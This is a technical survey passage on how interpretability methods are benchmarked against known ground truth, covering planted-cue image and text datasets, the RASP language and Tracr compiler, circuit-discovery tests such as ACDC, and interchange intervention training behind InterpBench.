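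That last result is hard to interpret. In the linear example, adding 1 to both inputs leaves the output at 0.5 but changes LRP's scores from (2.5, −2) to (3.5, −3). The new scores correctly describe two larger contributions that cancel. Yang and Kim counted only positive scores, so a patch whose effects cancel could be mistaken for an error by the method.

They also trained scene classifiers on data with dogs in between one and all ten kinds of scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, a dog was a perfect cue for that label. The classifier then recognized 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without one, so it used the dog but had also learned to recognize bamboo. An answer key that listed only the dog would have been incomplete, even though the dog alone was enough to identify the label in training.

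Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a clearer failure in a 2020 dataset by Adebayo and others. In its pictures of dogs and birds, the background predicted the animal perfectly, and under the answer key a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset, and it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

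### Making the original picture uninformative

Zhou and colleagues avoid this by changing the labels as well as the pictures. In the two-class case, they start with photographs of two similar birds, for example two species of tern:

1. Keep each picture's label with probability *r*, and otherwise switch it to the other species.
2. Add a watermark to every picture whose new label is "positive", and leave the others alone.

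If *r* is 0.8, a classifier that ignores the watermark can match at most 80% of the new labels, even if it identifies every bird correctly. In general, its highest expected accuracy is the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*, because it can predict the opposite species when *r* is below one half. Any higher accuracy must come from the watermark, apart from luck.

With *r* = 0.5, the birds give no information about the label, and the limit is 50%. Zhou and colleagues tested each pair of species on 200 pictures. The chance that a classifier without access to the watermark would get 190 right is below one in 10⁴⁰, so a classifier that does is relying almost entirely on the watermark.

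The correct answer is less exact for *r* = 0.8, because a perfect classifier may also use the bird. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to set a minimum for the watermark's share. On its own, the watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If the classifier already uses the bird to reach 80%, the watermark adds only 20. The average of these two gains is 35 points. The same calculation gives the bird 15, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit. This minimum depends on accepting the Shapley rule, whereas the result for *r* = 0.5 follows from the labels.

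The key also has to cover pictures without a watermark. A classifier can label a picture "negative" because the corner where the watermark would be is empty, so a map that highlights the empty corner is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore mark as relevant every region that any of the alterations could have changed. They point out that earlier benchmarks, including Yang and Kim's, often counted only the alteration for the class in question as relevant and could score correct maps as wrong.

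The researchers trained 100 classifiers with *r* = 0.5, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy, a correct map would put nearly all its credit in the altered region. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, came closest, with 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so a map that spread its credit evenly would have scored 40%. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also gave less credit to fainter watermarks even when the classifier relied on them, though people most need help finding faint cues.

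For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were otherwise random, the classifier must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Some researchers read attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position before it computed these weights. The weight on "beer" may therefore reflect information from the "the" before it, which is a good reason not to read attention weights as scores for words.

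### Letters and boxes

All of these cues occupy one region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test whether methods can handle reasoning that involves several regions. Its pictures have a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. There are twelve combinations, and the labels follow one of seven rules. Among them are:

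- **One object:** answer 1 if the large box is present.
- **Two objects:** answer 1 only if both boxes are present.
- **Conditional:** if the large box is present, answer 1 only if the small box is too. If there is no large box, ignore the small one and answer 0 for A and 1 for B.

Kim and colleagues verify that a trained classifier correctly labels new pictures of every combination. This is a much better check than overall accuracy on data with a correlated cue, because the combinations include cases where the letter and the boxes disagree. A classifier that used the letter instead of the boxes would fail on those cases.

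They count a map as successful if more than half of its credit falls on the relevant objects. Under the two simplest rules, most methods met this standard on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), deconvolution and guided backpropagation. But every method gave more credit to irrelevant objects as the pictures became more crowded, even though the rule stayed the same.

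The methods failed far more often on the more complex rules. On pictures with both relevant and irrelevant objects, only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, and it did so only for the two-box rule. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a user could not have inferred the rule from its maps. Results were even worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

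Some of the low scores are disputable. Under the conditional rule, a picture with only the large box gets the answer 0 because the small box is missing, but the answer key marks the large box as the region to highlight. Since boxes appear in random places, the evidence that one is missing is spread over the whole background. This cannot explain all the failures, because every method also did badly under that rule when both boxes were present and the correct region to highlight was clear.

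### Cutting the connections

Guaranteeing that a network cannot use part of its input is easier than guaranteeing that it does. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) describe a setting called DiFull, which arranges four photographs in a square and processes each separately, with its own final classification stage. The score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three because no connection leads from them to it. If an attribution method gives anything outside the top-left quarter credit for that score, it has made an error, whatever the network learned in training.

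In an ordinary test with such a square, the network processes all four photographs together. If the top-left one shows a dog and a map also highlights a different breed of dog elsewhere, the network may have used both. DiFull rules out that possibility. Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to see whether methods would still credit it.

Grad-CAM highlighted dog-like features even where they could not affect the score, because it averages the gradients over the whole picture to get one weight for each type of feature, then applies that weight everywhere. It was one of the best methods in Yang and Kim's comparison, which did not test for this mistake. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes, gave noisy results because irrelevant pixels share credit with relevant ones that happen to be visible at the same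 time.

Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, but this is an easy test for them because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. In the ordinary square, where all four photographs are connected, most of these methods spread positive credit almost as much outside the right photograph as inside it. LRP did well in both settings, but Rao and colleagues note that someone could build a network with identical outputs in which LRP passes credit to the disconnected photographs. This is possible because LRP violates Implementation Invariance.

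The guarantee also covers only the parts of the input that cannot affect the output. DiFull does not establish whether the network used the dog, its collar or the grass within the top-left photograph.

### How much of a heat map comes from the model?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) asked whether maps respond to what a classifier has learned about a cue or only to the cue's appearance. Classifiers were trained on photographs of cats and dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, and in the third, none did.

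The classifiers from the confounded setting clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similarly confounded data and fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. Classifiers from the balanced setting scored about 0.89 on both datasets.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. In all three settings, the area set aside for the watermark received about twice the average credit per pixel when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in credit, depending on the method. The choice between the confounded and balanced classifiers explained 2% to 3%.

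Some of the credit given to the watermark in the other two settings may be correct. A classifier trained on balanced data may need to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath it, which would make the watermark a suppressor. The watermark may also disrupt a classifier that has never seen one, and those classifiers did score somewhat lower on watermarked pictures. But an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced similar maps.

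Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers did equally well, but SHAP and one version of LRP now scored watermarked areas lower than the same areas without a watermark. The linear example suggests a reason. There, (2.5, −2) is the weights multiplied by the inputs, so methods of this kind tend to give large scores to large numbers, and reversing the scale turns a bright watermark's high values into low ones.

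This weakens one piece of evidence from the Clever Hans study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which heat maps highlighted a source tag on horse pictures. Clark and colleagues suggest that the maps may have highlighted the tag because it was conspicuous. The conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag still stands, because the study's cut-and-paste tests did not depend on the maps.

A test without pictures avoids conspicuous edges. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used 21 small datasets whose labels follow logical rules built from AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is true), with some irrelevant inputs added. They could generate every possible combination of inputs, and their main results cover only networks that classified all the held-out combinations correctly. They applied 14 attribution methods and trained 404,880 networks in total, including networks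 retrained on masked data. A method made an error if it ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one, and every method did so in at least one setting.

Their answer key allows for more than one answer. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, a map that highlights only A contains enough information, and so does one that highlights only B. Removing only A would not change the output, so A would look useless even though it is as relevant as B.

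A network can answer correctly on every combination of inputs and still differ from the rule. For example, an input that is irrelevant to the rule might shift the network's confidence from 98% to 95% without ever changing its answer. A method that reports this shift describes the network correctly, but it can score lower because the answer key describes the rule.

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, therefore set the weights of a small image classifier by hand instead of training it. They argue that this is simpler than designing a dataset from which a network can learn nothing unintended. They built their answer key by tracing each pixel's positive or negative contribution back from the output through the known weights. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad both had a precision of 0.7 for pixels that raised the score of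 the correct class, but only 0.44 and 0.47 for pixels that lowered it. The weights don't determine how to divide credit when either of two active inputs would have been enough, so Brandt and colleagues chose to split it between the two.

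## How does a compiler build a transformer whose algorithm is known?

Setting a transformer's weights by hand, as Brandt and colleagues did, usually takes too much work. A compiler automates the job by turning a short program into weights that make a transformer carry out that program. The algorithm is known because a person wrote the program.

A transformer cannot run every program. It has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step as many times as an input might require, and only its attention layers move information between token positions. A compiler for transformers therefore needs a programming language with the same limits.

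### A language with a transformer's limits

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program works on sequences that have one entry for each input token. A function that produces such a sequence from the input is called a sequence operation. Two are built in: `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counted from 0. For the input "hello", `tokens` returns h, e, l, l, o and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

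Programmers build new sequence operations from these in two ways. One is an elementwise operation, which computes each entry from the values at the same position. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 for "hello".

Combining information from different positions takes two instructions. `select` compares every position with every other and records each result as true or false in a square grid called a selector. `aggregate` then takes a sequence and, for each row of the grid, averages the entries that the row marks as true. If the sequence is 10, 20, 30 and the three rows select the first entry, the first two entries and all three, the result is 10, 15, 20.

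Each part of the language has a counterpart in a transformer:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | the input embeddings, which are the first values in the residual stream |
| other sequence operations | values that layers add to the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | MLP layer |
| selector | attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from each other position |
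| `aggregate` | the averaging done by an attention head |

A transformer trained on a task may not learn the algorithm that a person would write for it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks for which they had RASP programs. On one version of a task that involves counting how often each token occurs, the trained attention pattern closely resembled the program's. On list reversal, one head matched the program, but another had apparently learned a different way to find the length of the list. Their sorting program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer sorted about as well. The one-layer transformers seemed to exploit the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol appeared.

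A RASP program describes one way a transformer could do a task. To get a transformer that definitely does it that way, someone has to convert the program into weights, a step Weiss and colleagues left to others.

### From program to weights in six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing compiler. Tracr works in six steps:

1. **Draw the program as a graph.** Each operation becomes a node, with arrows from the operations whose results it uses.
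2. **List the values each node can take.** The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. This is called a one-hot encoding. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number.
3. **Translate each node separately.** Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which act as lookup tables when the variables are categorical. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
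4. **Assign the blocks to layers.** Each block has to come after the blocks it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model is sometimes larger than necessary.
5. **Put the model together.** Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable and reserved for it in all layers.
6. **Write out the weight matrices.**

Until the last step, the compiler represents the model in an intermediate language called Craft, where every dimension is labeled with the variable it holds.

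Step 3 is complicated because a selector contains only true and false, whereas an attention head uses softmax to convert scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each position's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others 0, so an unselected position's weight is e¹⁰⁰ times smaller than a selected one's, or practically zero.

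If a row selects no position, all its scores are 0 and the head would average over the whole input. Tracr prevents this by putting a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input and giving that token a score of 50 for ordinary averaging. The token then gets almost all the weight when nothing is selected and almost none otherwise.

### One program, layer by layer

The main example in the Tracr paper is `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

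```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, which Lindner and colleagues label as follows:

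- Five encode the position, from 0 to 4.
- Six encode the token: a, b, c, x, the beginning-of-sequence token, or a padding token.
- One always holds the number 1, which other parts of the model use as a constant.
- One holds `is_x`.
- One holds `frac_prevs`, the output.

The input embeddings fill the first twelve dimensions, and the last two start at zero. For the input "x a c x", for example, the position of the "a" starts with a 1 in the dimensions for the token a, position 1, and the constant.

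The model has four layers, but only two of them do anything:

1. **First attention layer:** changes nothing. Tracr's models always begin with an attention layer, and this program needs an MLP layer first.
2. **First MLP layer:** looks up each token and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the `is_x` dimension.
3. **Second attention layer:** averages those marks with a single head and writes the results into the `frac_prevs` dimension.
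4. **Second MLP layer:** changes nothing.

The head in the second attention layer does the following at each position:

| Token | `is_x` | Marks averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

These averages must exclude the beginning-of-sequence token. If the head gave it as much weight as a selected position, the first result would be 1/2 instead of 1.

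The model's output is whatever the `frac_prevs` dimension holds at the end: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### What the answer key contains

The answer key for this model lists its two active components, what each computes, and which dimensions each uses. The MLP layer uses the token dimensions, while the attention head uses the position dimensions to set its attention weights and then averages the values of `is_x`. The key also gives the meaning of all 14 dimensions, and anyone can run the program to find the correct value of each variable for any input.

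The answer key for a planted cue identifies only which parts of the input matter. A compiled model's key also covers the internal steps, so it can distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One checks the pair with a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. When compiled with Tracr, the two programs gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, but their answer keys differ.

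### The first tests of circuit discovery

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used compiled models to test a new method, ACDC. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose edges connect its components. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the activation passing along each edge in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

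Some of the test cases were circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in language models, including the one in GPT-2 small that picks the right name. Conmy and colleagues warned that these hand-derived circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. They also used two compiled models, whose reference circuits don't have this problem. The circuit has 10 edges in `frac_prevs` and 15 in a three-layer model that reverses a list.

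ACDC was compared with two older methods adapted to the task. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. The scores below show how well each method separated edges in the circuit from the rest. A perfect method would score 1, and a random ranking about 0.5.

| Model | Replacement activation | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
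|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| `frac_prevs` | from another input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| list reversal | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| list reversal | from another input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

These scores contradict the paper's main text, which says that ACDC did best on list reversal with activations from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues calculated the scores pessimistically where they had no results between two thresholds, so a score of 0.2 does not necessarily mean that ACDC preferred the wrong edges.

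ACDC's perfect scores when it replaces outputs with zeros are weak evidence that it would do as well on ordinary models. A component that a compiled model doesn't use usually outputs exactly zero, so replacing its output with zero changes nothing, and ACDC deletes its edges however low the threshold is. Components of ordinary models rarely output exactly zero. On the name task in GPT-2 small, ACDC scored 0.869 using activations from other inputs as replacements and only 0.539 using zeros, although the answer key for that task was one of those made by hand.

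Replacing activations with those from another input causes a different problem in compiled models. The attention pattern of the head in `frac_prevs` depends only on position, and each position has the same encoding in every input. Swapping in position information from another input therefore changes nothing, so ACDC would delete edges that the algorithm needs. Conmy and colleagues had to randomize the position encodings in the replacement inputs before ACDC could find any of the parts that depend only on position.

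*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports a perfect score of 1.0 on four compiled Tracr models, including `frac_prevs` and list reversal. Its method finds circuits with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. The method normally compares inputs that call for the circuit with inputs that don't, but a compiled model performs only one task, so every input calls for the circuit. The paper also notes that active heads are obviously more likely to belong to the circuit. In a model where most components outside the circuit output nothing, that alone could explain much of the perfect score.

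### More programs and larger ones

Two models are too few to compare methods properly, and RASP programs are hard to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write them. They chose 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. A version of GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of the tasks, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. In another test, on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 with up to five attempts at each. It could write 96% of the programs in Python, which suggests that the difficulty lay in RASP rather than in the tasks.

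Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It compiles and runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 test inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that would not compile to equivalent weights.
4. It converts to weights without an error.
5. The finished transformer also gives the right output on the 1,000 inputs.

Checks 3 and 5 are necessary because the answer key is wrong if the weights do not carry out the program. The resulting models have up to 2.7 million parameters, though most of the programs use only about 3 to 10 RASP functions. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and Tracr's weights are very unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) later used 59 of the programs as blueprints for transformers trained to follow a known circuit.

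Tracr also limits how complicated a program can be, because its lookup tables have an entry for every combination of input values. A program that checks whether five letters spell one of 1,000 listed words would need a table with 26⁵ entries, or nearly 12 million, almost all of them "no". *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a list of rules that covers only the cases in which something has to change. The same program could then use 1,000 rules, one for each listed word.

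ALTA also allows loops. All the layers of its compiled models share the same weights, so running another layer repeats the same step. One example program finds whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In each layer, the next position to the right combines its own digit with the finished result of its left neighbour. For the input 1, 0, 1:

- At the start, the first position is already finished, with the result 1.
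- The first layer combines that 1 with the second digit, 0, and gets 1.
- The second layer combines this 1 with the third digit, 1, and gets 0, so the number of 1s is even.

If the model runs more layers, the same program works for longer inputs, up to the maximum length chosen at compilation. Like Tracr, ALTA assumes that each attention head either selects a position or ignores it, and cannot represent outputs that are probabilities, such as a language model's.

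*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies the ALTA compiler to produce transformers with fewer weights, partly by storing yes-or-no variables in one dimension instead of two. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes code that compiles Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, into transformers that write out their intermediate steps. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, still lists program size and the variety of operations as significant limits.

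By late 2026, language models could also write weights without a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading models, given a game's description and source code, wrote the weights of small networks that play it. In one of these networks, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of its units act as on/off switches. The models also wrote design notes explaining their choices. These notes are a weaker answer key than a compiled program because the process doesn't guarantee that the weights do what the notes describe. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) presents a related method that starts from explanations and uses them to write and test weights.

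### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero. They compared the weights of the first MLP layer in three transformers that compute `frac_prevs`: one compiled by Tracr, one trained normally, and one trained to follow the known circuit. The compiled weights had by far the most unusual distribution.

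Tracr also gives every variable its own dimensions and reserves them in every layer. The `frac_prevs` dimension, for instance, stays empty until the second attention layer. Because each dimension has one meaning, anyone can read the variables directly from a Tracr model's activations. Lindner and colleagues expect trained models to use a more compressed representation and to reuse dimensions for several features. A method could exploit the simpler layout of compiled models, so they consider success on those models a minimum requirement.

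Neither Tracr nor ALTA includes layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before each layer. Leaving it out makes compilation much simpler, because with it the 1/2 in the `frac_prevs` dimension might reach the next layer as 0.3 or 0.01, depending on the values in the other dimensions.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, found a way to compile programs for models that can multiply a compiled value by an unknown factor, which varies more than 250-fold between tokens. Sah stores a fixed reference number next to each value. Both are multiplied by the same factor, so dividing the scaled value by the scaled reference cancels it. For example, if the value is 7, the reference is 1 and the factor is 0.02, the next layer receives 0.14 and 0.02, whose ratio is 7. The layers have no division operation, so the compiler approximates division with a sum over many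 units that respond at different scales.

Sah used this to add arithmetic circuits to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. The models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy, respectively, on addition, subtraction and multiplication with numbers of up to six digits. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists other projects from 2026 that have compiled processors and a file system into Qwen models.

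Sah wanted reliable arithmetic, but the result is also a known circuit inside an ordinary language model. The circuit is still unusually tidy, because the compiler widens the residual stream and puts the circuit in the new dimensions, away from everything the model learned in training.

### Making a compiled model more natural

Some of the tidiness is easy to remove. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream would spread each variable over many dimensions. The builder knows the rotation and can apply it to the answer key too. However, the variables would still be at right angles to one another, and the model would still have more dimensions than it needs.

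They therefore tried to compress the residual stream. They trained a single matrix that gives each of the original dimensions a direction in a smaller space, and all layers read and wrote through this matrix. The other weights stayed fixed. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

error = (difference in the final output) + (squared differences in the output of every layer)

The second part was there to keep the compressed model close to the original algorithm.

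For `frac_prevs`, about 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8. The variables most important to the task (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the dimension for the token x) mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for a, b and c disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is x. The position dimensions overlapped, which is known as superposition and can work here because each token has only one position. Gupta and colleagues object that this kind of compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero remain.

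The second test used a program that sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, and that count is the number's position in the sorted list, counting from 0. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, only one number is smaller than 3, so 3 belongs in position 1.

An attention head can only average, so Tracr computes a count from an average. To count the numbers smaller than a given number, the head selects them and the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the value 1 while the rest have 0. With *w* smaller numbers, the average is 1/(1 + *w*). The next MLP layer takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1 to get *w*. For the number 3, which has one smaller number in the input, the average is 1/2 and the MLP layer outputs 1. A second attention layer then moves each number to its sorted position.

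The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's. The average cosine similarity between them, which would be 1 if the vectors pointed in the same direction, stayed around 0.8, even though training had penalised these differences. Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variable for the target position. The original model has a separate dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a number in a single dimension.

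The original answer key is therefore wrong for the compressed model. Scoring against it would penalize a method that correctly found the single dimension and reward one that reported a separate direction for each position. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use. They spotted the change by comparing the two models layer by layer, but to write an exact key for the new model, someone would have to work out its algorithm from its weights and activations, which compiled models were meant to make unnecessary.

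## How can a trained transformer be made to follow a known circuit?

When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled model, training changed how the model stored a position, which made part of the answer key wrong. But training can also make a model match an answer key. A researcher can choose a circuit, take a transformer with random weights, and train it so that particular components have to perform the roles the circuit assigns them. Gradient descent sets every weight, as in an ordinary model, but the researcher still knows which component does what. Gupta and colleagues call such transformers semi-synthetic.

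### Swapping activations in a circuit and a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique, interchange intervention training, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They designed it to build existing knowledge about a task into a network, but it is also suitable for testing interpretability methods.

Their smallest example is a network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The chosen circuit stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and answers "true" if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

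h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

It answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four possible inputs. Training then checks whether it is right in the way the circuit prescribes:

1. Pair h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0).
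3. Run the circuit on the base, but give V₁ the value it has on the source. V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is still 1, so the circuit answers "true".
4. Do the same in the network. On the source, h₁ is 0.45, and on the base, h₂ is 0.5. They add up to 0.95, so the network answers "false".
5. Penalise the difference between the two answers and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The network fails here because it can't get past 1 without the small amounts that each hidden unit receives from the other input. There are 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs times two variables), and the network matches the circuit on 26 of them, or 81.25%. After one training step on a swap like this one, it matched the circuit on all 32 and still computed AND correctly.

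In symbols, let C be the circuit and N the network, and let N(b; P←s) be the network's output on base *b* when component P has the value it would have on source *s*. If P is paired with the circuit variable V, the loss is

L_swap = Σ Loss( C(b; V←s), N(b; P←s) )

The sum runs over pairs of inputs *b* and *s*, and "Loss" is any standard measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the squared difference. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning each swap has the same effect in both. They regard such a circuit as a faithful interpretation of the network.

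### Hidden work in the unpaired components

Gupta and colleagues found a gap in this guarantee. The training swaps only components that have a partner in the circuit, so it never checks what the others do. In their example, the circuit computes 3x + 2, and only one of the network's three components has a partner in it.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose that the network adds up its three components, that the paired one computes 3x, and that the unpaired ones, A and B, compute x and 2 − x. The total is always 3x + 2. With a base of 4 and a source of 1, the swaps turn out as follows:

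| Swapped component | Paired | A | B | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 4 | −2 | 14 | 14 |
| paired | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 12 | 1 | −2 | 11 | 14 |

Interchange intervention training tests only the first two rows, and the network passes. The third row shows that the output also depends on A. An answer key that lists only the paired component would be wrong, and a circuit discovery method would score lower for correctly reporting A.

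On his web page about the project, Gupta describes a similar counterexample to the proof by Geiger and colleagues. In it, the loss is exactly zero, but changing one unit outside the circuit flips the network's answer. The proof is valid for swaps of paired components, but anyone building a network to serve as ground truth also needs to know that components outside the circuit don't affect its answer.

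The strict version of the training therefore adds a second loss. Let U be a component with no partner in the circuit and y_b the correct output for the base:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b; U←s) )

Giving an unpaired component its value from another input must not change the answer. The third row of the table would now incur a penalty, because the output is 11 and should be 14. A third loss, Σ Loss( y_b, N(b) ), keeps the network accurate when no values are swapped. Gupta and colleagues also considered freezing the weights outside the circuit and stopping gradients from reaching them, but neither worked as well as the loss on unpaired components.

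The strict loss still lets an unpaired component contribute a constant. If A always output 0 and B always output 2, every swap would give the right answer, even though the network would need B to get from 3x to 3x + 2.

Swapping one unpaired component at a time, as the original strict training did, leaves another loophole. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, consider a model with two spare attention heads. Both could do the same job as the head in the circuit, and a later MLP layer could compare the results and ignore whichever disagrees. No single swap would then change the output, so the spare heads would avoid the penalty. This is speculation about what training might find, but GPT-2 small does have backup heads of roughly this kind. To close the loophole, they include each unpaired component in a swap with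 50% probability, so that training sometimes disturbs both spare heads at once.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of models. The first version, from 2024, had 17 models, and a later revision had 86. All but one follow circuits that Tracr compiled from programs. The tasks are small, such as removing repeated neighbours from a list, flagging spam keywords, or computing the running fraction of "x" (`frac_prevs`).

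For each program, Gupta and colleagues used the compiled model as the circuit and trained a new transformer to match it. They gave the new transformer up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would have no role. They matched each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth. They trained the 16 models in the main evaluation until every swap on a held-out set of inputs gave the required output. Training one model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

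The exception is a transformer trained on the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Its circuit has three steps instead of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit. It detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the other one. Each step corresponds to a whole layer. The 69 models added later use the random swaps that Anders and Garriga-Alonso proposed, but the 16 main models do not.

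To check that the models followed their known circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped components one at a time and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output practically every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed it at most 9% of the time, and in most models almost never. Models trained without the strict loss did much worse, and several of their components outside the circuit had large effects on the output.

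One answer key looks doubtful even on this test. In the model that copies its input, swapping a component that the key lists as part of the circuit had no effect. A circuit discovery method that left this component out would score lower, although the output doesn't seem to depend on it.

### Other ablations give other answers

The models were trained on swaps, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the check with other kinds of ablation. Replacing a component with its average gave nearly the same results as swapping, but replacing it with zeros did not. In the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the spam model, zeroing the components in the circuit changed none of the outputs, while zeroing one outside it changed a tenth of them.

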